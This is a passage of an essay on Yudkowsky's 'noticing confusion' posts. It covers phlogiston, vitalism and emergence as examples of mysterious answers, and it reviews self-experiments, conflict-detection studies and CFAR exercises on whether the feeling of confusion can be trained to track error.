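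As another commenter objected, phlogiston was a wrong model, and a wrong model gives wrong answers even to someone who never counts anything twice. Showing that people double-count would require giving them a correct model and watching them draw excessive conclusions from it, and Yudkowsky cites no such experiment. He also thought that a properly designed AI would avoid the error through correct bookkeeping alone. Robin Hanson replied that Pearl's method works only when the network has no loops. Soldiers standing in a ring would have the same problem, since their count would never end.

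### What phlogiston did predict

Several readers defended the chemists. One pointed out that phlogiston theory implied that substances lose weight when they burn, but metals gain weight as they rust, which counted heavily against the theory. The same reader credited it with connecting burning, rusting and breathing, which all involve oxygen.

The historical record supports them. In the early 1780s the English chemist Joseph Priestley came to believe that "inflammable air", now called hydrogen, was phlogiston. Chemists already held that a metal loses phlogiston when it burns and turns into a powder, or calx. If Priestley was right, a calx heated in hydrogen should absorb the gas and become metal again. He used a lens to focus sunlight onto lead calx in a vessel of hydrogen standing over water. The volume of gas shrank, and lead appeared. In modern terms, the hydrogen had pulled oxygen out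 of the calx and formed water, which Priestley was unlikely to notice because the vessel already stood over water. His theory was false, but he had used it to predict a result he did not yet know, which is a forward message.

The philosopher Alan Musgrave argued in "Why Did Oxygen Supplant Phlogiston?" (1976) that phlogiston theory was a productive research programme for much of the century. He thought it lost to oxygen because its defenders later had to keep adjusting it to fit new results. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, goes further in *Is Water H₂O?* (2012), arguing that chemists gave phlogiston up too soon.

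Yudkowsky's charge fits some of the late adjustments to phlogiston theory better than it fits the theory itself. To explain why metals grew heavier, a few defenders proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. A chemist who gives phlogiston positive weight in wood and negative weight in iron can explain any change in weight. Some chemists made that choice under pressure, but Priestley's experiment shows that others risked being wrong. Like "heat conduction", "phlogiston" could be a fake explanation or a real one, depending on who used it.

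### The vital force

The third case is vitalism, the view that living things contain a force or principle that dead matter lacks. Yudkowsky opens *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* with three passages from the physicist Lord Kelvin, who calls the influence of life on matter "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". Yudkowsky considers the vital force worse than phlogiston because it mainly stopped people from asking questions. Someone who attributes a hand's movement to a vital force still can't predict whether the moving hand will give off heat or absorb it.

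He calls such an explanation a *mysterious answer*, and gives four signs by which to recognize one:

1. It puts an end to curiosity without constraining anticipation.
2. It has no moving parts. It names a solid, featureless substance or force, and offers no mechanism that anyone could take apart.
3. The people who offer it are proud of their ignorance, and speak of how the phenomenon defeats ordinary science.
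4. Once they have given the answer, the phenomenon is as mysterious as it was before.

The list rests on Yudkowsky's claim that nothing is mysterious in itself. A person's ignorance of how muscles work is a fact about that person, not about the muscles. For Yudkowsky, a question can therefore be mysterious but an answer can't be, and people who find life wonderful *because* they don't understand it are worshipping their own ignorance. If confusion is always a fact about someone's model, it can show that the model needs work, but never that the world contains something inexplicable.

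A reader called Roy found an inconsistency. Yudkowsky had written that the vital force could explain any observation, but also that the chemist Friedrich Wöhler had dealt vitalism a major blow by synthesizing urea, which would be impossible if vitalism were compatible with every observation. Roy suggested that vitalists had believed something definite, that living processes differ in kind from those of dead matter and that chemistry couldn't be used to study them. This belief was false, but it ruled out some observations. Yudkowsky answered, "A fair point!", and conceded that every such doctrine prohibits one experience, the discovery of a non-mysterious explanation.

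The concession covers less than the objection does. Making urea in a flask is a particular laboratory result, not an explanation of life. A vitalist who held that only living bodies could produce such compounds had assigned that result a low probability, so that version of vitalism passes Yudkowsky's own test for a real belief.

The history is also more complicated than the post suggests. Yudkowsky calls the synthesis "later", but Wöhler made urea in 1828, and the earliest of the three Kelvin passages dates from 1852. If urea had refuted vitalism, Kelvin was still defending it 24 years afterwards. Historians have long doubted that it did. Douglas McKie called the story a chemical legend in *Nature* in 1944, and John Brooke (1968) and Peter Ramberg (2000) reached similar conclusions in the journal *Ambix*. Wöhler himself pointed out to his former teacher, Jöns Jacob Berzelius, that the cyanate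 he had started from came originally from organic material, so a vitalist could say that the vital force had already acted on it. Chemists at the time were at least as interested in the fact that urea and ammonium cyanate contain the same elements in the same proportions. No single experiment ended vitalism, which declined over decades as chemists made more and more organic compounds.

The synthesis of urea would not have troubled Kelvin much either, because his claim was about how living things direct the motion of particles, in free will and in the growth of plants from seed, and not about which compounds a chemist can make. Some readers thought that Yudkowsky had treated him unfairly, since "hitherto entered on" limits the claim to the science of his day. Others answered that nobody who writes "infinitely" expects an early solution. In the same lecture as his mysterious answer about the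 will, Kelvin also denied that the body is a heat engine and compared it to an electric motor running off a battery, in a passage that Yudkowsky omits. That comparison was specific and largely correct. Muscles turn roughly a quarter of their chemical energy into work, and a heat engine with its cool end at body temperature would need a hot end of at least 140°C to match them.

One commenter thought vitalism had been a reasonable conjecture before anyone knew biochemistry, when every physical account of life was an obvious failure, and that the name could at least serve as a placeholder for whatever came next. The philosopher Henri Bergson, who coined the phrase *élan vital* in 1907, had similarly described the older "vital principle" as a label on our ignorance that reminds us of it. Yudkowsky replied to the commenter that this kind of reasoning had once led him into error. He wrote that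 we should remember how sensible a mistake sounded at the time so that we learn that sounding sensible isn't enough, and that a new idea must improve our predictions.

In *The Futility of Emergence*, posted on 26 August, Yudkowsky makes the same criticism of a modern word, "emergence". He argues that saying "intelligence is an emergent phenomenon" adds no predictions, although "emerges from" is harmless when a specific model follows it. *Emergence Spirals*, a 2025 reply on LessWrong, accepts that people overuse the term but still uses it to classify systems, such as eyes that evolved separately and share a function but not their parts. A commenter objected that redefining the word does not answer a complaint about how people already use it.

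## Noticing confusion as a skill, and whether it can be trained

LessWrong has turned the lesson of the chest-pain story into a skill called "Noticing Confusion". Its two-sentence page on the skill defines it as noticing the "tiny note of discord", a quiet sense that something is off, which people's minds produce when what they see differs from what they expected. The page adds that learning to make this signal fully conscious and pay attention to it takes much skill.

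The definition keeps Yudkowsky's idea that the feeling is faint and easily missed. It leaves out his 2007 conclusion that either the model or the story must be false, and the argument from probability behind it. It also contains no warning about false alarms. The definition is about things people see, whereas the 2007 post was about a story Yudkowsky heard. Someone who watches an odd event has no storyteller to doubt, so they have little to doubt except their own model.

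Making the feeling conscious would not have been enough for Yudkowsky in the chat room, because he was already aware of it. He lacked the other half of the skill, acting on the feeling.

### The tiny note of discord

The phrase is the title of a post from 23 September 2008, *That Tiny Note of Discord*, in which Yudkowsky describes how he began to give up a belief he had held in 1997. He had thought that any superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would automatically do what was right. He admitted that he didn't know what made anything right, but he had an argument that seemed to make this ignorance harmless. If life has no meaning, nothing is right, so it doesn't matter what the superintelligence does. If life has meaning, the superintelligence would work out what was right and do it. He later decided that his mistake was assuming, without argument, that what is right must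 be able to persuade every possible mind.

By 2000 Yudkowsky had also concluded that if anything was right, building a superintelligence was, so nobody could have a legitimate conflict of interest over it. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them *even if life is meaningless*. He could easily answer that if life is meaningless, there is nothing especially right about respecting people's preferences. But the people with that preference are alive now, and they have a reason to oppose his project and support one that would spare them whether or not life has meaning. That is a conflict of interest, which his theory had ruled out.

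At this point Yudkowsky wanted to repair the theory rather than abandon it, partly because he was a perfectionist and partly because of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute. Atkins would presumably prefer to live even if life were meaningless, and Yudkowsky didn't want him to pay for something he would regret. So Yudkowsky began working out a fallback morality that programmers could write into an AI. For the first time he had to think about the details without relying on a mysterious essence of rightness, and over the following years he came to see what was wrong with his old view.

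In the chat room, too, he had patched his beliefs to fit an awkward fact, and that was his mistake. But the patch about paramedics needed no further thought, while a morality for an AI had to be precise enough to program. Yudkowsky credits the detailed work and says his reasons for starting it didn't matter. The post is therefore better evidence for the value of following up small doubts than for any special skill in noticing them. It is also another single case, which he picked because the doubt turned out to be important.

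### Facts that don't fit and concepts that don't make sense

Yudkowsky was confused in two ways in 2000. He noticed a fact that did not fit his theory, and he was using a concept, rightness, that he could not make sense of. People call both "confusion", but they are different problems. A fact can fail to fit a theory only if the theory is definite enough to make the fact improbable, as a late train is on a reliable line. Someone with a muddled concept may have no definite expectations, so nothing surprises them, but they contradict themselves when they try to explain what they mean.

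"Deconfusion" addresses the second problem. Nate Soares (2018) used the term in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* for the research aim of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. He defined it roughly as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". As a ten-year-old, he had wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to show that 8 equals 0. No observation had surprised him and nobody had told him anything false, so neither half of Yudkowsky's neon sign applies in any obvious way. Learning the more coherent concepts that mathematicians had developed helped him.

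MIRI wanted similar progress on ideas such as "optimization" and "aiming" an AI at a task, because its researchers expected powerful AI to be dangerous if its builders didn't understand these ideas. Soares wrote that if someone pressed him to explain these words, he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense, and he took this as a sign that he was still confused. Like Yudkowsky in 2007, he treated his own unease as evidence, but he noticed it by trying to explain a concept rather than by comparing a report with a model. LessWrong's *Deconfusion* entry notes that people also use the term outside AI research.

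### Five weeks with a counter

In a post that GreaterWrong dates to 20 February 2014, a LessWrong user called whales reported a self-experiment in training the skill of noticing confusion. The method came from cognitive-behavioral therapy, where patients may use a wrist counter to record each time they catch themselves in a particular thought or habit. Pressing the button draws their attention to the thought or habit, and the rising number is a small reward.

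Whales used a counter on a phone's home screen, two presses away, and added one for each unresolved conflict noticed between two beliefs. Simply failing to understand something did not count, nor did a conflict that whales resolved before reaching for the phone. The evening before starting, whales spent a couple of hours reading a difficult paper and looking for such conflicts. During the experiment, whales tried to keep working hours and the amount of reading steady.

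Most of the confusions arose in demanding academic work, but some came up in everyday life. Whales noticed that a recipe gave the wrong baking time and avoided overbaking the cookies. On an outing, Whales worked out why the landmarks seemed to be in the wrong places, rather than just following the group.

The total was 150 confusions in 35 days, or about 4.3 a day, though the count varied widely from day to day. By the third week the average had risen by one standard deviation of the weekly average, roughly one extra confusion a day, and it stayed at least that high in weeks four and five. Whales calculated that if nothing had really changed, the probability of three such weeks would be 0.16³, or 0.0041, because a single week has about a 16% chance of being more than one standard deviation above the true average.

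A reader pointed out that this treats the first week's average as the true average, though seven days are too few for that. If the first week happened to be low, all three later weeks would look high. The reader simulated 100,000 five-week periods with a constant rate of 150 confusions per 35 days. Weeks three to five all exceeded the threshold in 8,296 of them, so a rise like this would occur about one time in twelve (0.083) without any improvement. A standard test for an upward trend gave 0.076. Whales accepted the correction.

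Even if the rise were certain, it would show only that whales was noticing more confusions. It wouldn't show whether whales had a better sense of what is wrong or was just readier to press the button. Suppose that someone hears 100 false reports and 100 true ones, and before training feels confused by 40 of the false ones and 20 of the true ones. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the feeling doubles the odds that a report is false. If training raises the numbers to 60 and 30, the count goes from 60 to 90, but the ratio is still 2. The person catches more falsehoods but also has more false alarms, and each feeling of confusion is no stronger evidence than before. If training instead raises the numbers to 60 and 20, the count reaches only 80, but the ratio rises to 3.

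Whales reported that nothing counted during the experiment had turned out to be unimportant. This is encouraging, but whales both chose what to count and judged its importance. An investigation can also be worthwhile even if it finds nothing wrong. The counter also has no record of the confusions that whales missed.

### Whether doubt tracks error

Researchers need problems with known answers to measure how well the feeling of confusion tracks error. Psychologists who study *conflict detection* use such problems to test whether people who give a wrong intuitive answer have some sense that it is wrong. In *Biased but in Doubt*, De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011) gave 247 Belgian undergraduates short descriptions of people drawn at random from a group. In one problem of this type, the group contains 995 women and 5 men, and Jo, who is 23, is finishing an engineering degree and likes beer and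 loud music. Most people say that Jo is a man. Even if the description is ten times as likely to fit a man as a woman, the odds that Jo is a man are only 50 to 995, or a chance of about 5%.

The students answered 20% of these conflict problems correctly. They got 95% right when the experimenters switched the group sizes so that the description and the numbers supported the same answer. After each problem they rated their confidence from 0% to 100%, and their ratings were about 10 points lower on the conflict problems. The drop was just as large for wrong answers alone. A second experiment, with 147 students and a different type of problem, found a similar drop. In a third, confidence fell by 10 points among adolescents of about 16 but by only 4 points among those of about 13.

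De Neys and colleagues concluded that people who give the biased answer know at some level that it is questionable, even though they rarely mention the group sizes when they think aloud. This resembles what Yudkowsky described, a faint signal that people feel and override. The signal isn't universal, however. If differences between people follow a bell curve, the published statistics for wrong answers imply that only about seven students in ten were less confident on the conflict problems. Janssen, Velinga and colleagues (2021), in *Recognizing biased reasoning*, also found a drop in confidence when people judged other people's decisions, which is closer to the position of someone listening to a story.

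A person whose confidence drops by 10 points can still be quite sure of a wrong answer. Mata (2023), in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, studied people's confidence in their answers to puzzles like this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much does the ball cost? Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. In the first two of his four studies, with 59 and 90 students, people who got such puzzles wrong were as confident as people who answered general knowledge questions correctly. In the third study, people's average confidence in their wrong answers was 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 9.

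People in all four studies were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. But their confidence separated right from wrong answers less well on the trick puzzles, which had a tempting wrong answer, than on ordinary questions. Similarly, a ready phrase like "heat conduction" can stop a student from feeling puzzled. Mata argues that sensing something different about a problem is far from knowing that one's answer is wrong.

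*Conflict detection with invalid inferences* (Kosourikhina and Handley, 2025) challenges the link between doubt and error more directly. The study asked 94 students whether the conclusions of short arguments followed from the premises. One argument started from the premise that any animal with a beak is a bird, and concluded that a particular bird must have a beak. The conclusion is believable, but the argument is invalid because the first premise allows for birds without beaks. If doubt tracked error, the students should have been least confident about the arguments that misled the most of them.

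| Argument | Conclusion | Correct answers | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Believable | 82% | 76 |
| Valid | Unbelievable | 56% | 69 |
| Invalid | Unbelievable | 51% | 66 |
| Invalid | Believable | 28% | 72 |

With valid arguments, students were less confident where they made more mistakes, as De Neys would predict. The pattern reversed with invalid arguments. Students did worst when the conclusion was believable, as in the argument about beaks, yet they were more confident there than when the conclusion was unbelievable. In a second experiment, with 151 students, confidence was again higher for wrong answers on invalid arguments with believable conclusions than for correct answers on those with unbelievable conclusions.

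To see why, the researchers also gave the students arguments made of nonsense words, with seven seconds to judge each. In the first experiment, the students accepted 73% of the valid arguments and 66% of the invalid ones, so both usually felt valid. The argument about beaks feels valid and has a believable conclusion, so nothing seems wrong. Another argument started from the premise that any animal that meows is a dog, and concluded that a particular dog must meow. This also feels valid, but its conclusion is absurd, so students hesitated even when they rightly rejected it. Students doubted their answers when their intuitions conflicted, which happened with some wrong answers and some right ones.

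This fits Yudkowsky's account better than it fits the hope that confusion can reveal errors of every kind. Confusion depends on a person's model, so it can't reveal a mistake that is in both the model and the report.

The signal also varies with the task. Pennycook (2011) varied the group sizes across five experiments in *Conflict detection in dual-process theory* and found that people slowed down on conflict problems only when the numbers were as extreme as 995 to 5. *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks* found slower and less confident answers with more moderate numbers too, so the disagreement is partly about how strong a conflict must be before people notice it. *Conflict detection across various probabilistic reasoning tasks* (2026) compared three kinds of probability problem. Fewer people detected the conflict in more complex problems, and there was little sign that those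 who detected it in one kind also detected it in another.

This is a problem for anyone hoping to train one general skill, because practice on simple puzzles may not help with harder questions. Beucler (2025) modelled how people combine stereotypes with group sizes, and the model predicts that thinking for longer will not necessarily make people who rely heavily on stereotypes more accurate. Beucler found that these people are less sensitive to their own errors, because the group sizes affect neither their choices nor their confidence.

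### Teaching people to notice

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs reasoning workshops, introduced the skill in its newsletter with a detective story. A detective is searching a desk by an open window when it starts to rain again, and she shuts the window to protect the papers. Then she realizes that it has been raining on and off all day, so the papers should already be wet unless someone opened the window recently. She steps aside just in time to avoid a blow from a club. CFAR warns that most mistakes are harder to spot, and that it is "hard to train well-calibrated confusion", meaning confusion whose strength matches the chance that something is wrong.

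At its workshops, CFAR taught tools for spotting such clues. It also sent newsletter readers a checklist of habits in monthly installments, starting with noticing confusion and observing one's own beliefs in detail. Moore (2016), in *Want to become more rational in your daily life?*, recommended the checklist as an aid to regular, honest self-assessment. CFAR asked readers to send in stories about using the habits. Such stories can show how people apply the advice, but people are more likely to report a doubt that proved right than a false alarm, and they can't report an error they never noticed.

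One way to turn noticing into action is a trigger-action plan, a decision made in advance about how to respond to a particular cue. Metabstract's *A short account on Noticing*, which grew out of a training for CFAR instructors, describes using feelings and thoughts as the cues. For example, a person might resolve to ask one more question before accepting any explanation that feels forced. This addresses the step Yudkowsky missed in the chat room, because the person has already decided what to do when they notice the feeling.

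Other people have practised on games, where a player who suspects a mistake can often find out within minutes whether there was one. That is seldom possible with a story in a chat room. The blogger behind Agenty Duck (2015) played 2048, a puzzle about sliding numbered tiles, and clicked a knitting counter after each error of judgement but not after bad luck. The blogger reported learning to tell the two apart and coming to enjoy catching mistakes. *Scaffolding for "Noticing Metacognition"* recommends the puzzle game *Baba Is You* for practising noticing surprise, confusion and the nagging feeling of being off track. But the 2026 finding about different kinds of problem is a reason to doubt that progress in games would carry over to stories like the one in the chat room.

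A fair test of any of these methods would give people a mix of true and false reports before and after training and ask them to mark the ones that felt wrong. Researchers could count false alarms as well as the false reports people caught. An untrained comparison group would show how much people improve just from having taken the test before.

A person can also routinely look for a rival explanation, even when the first one feels satisfactory and causes no confusion. Mata describes earlier experiments in which people who had answered wrongly were then shown the correct answer as just one possibility. Their confidence in their own answers fell dramatically. In other experiments, thinking of answers someone else might give also made people less sure of their original ones.
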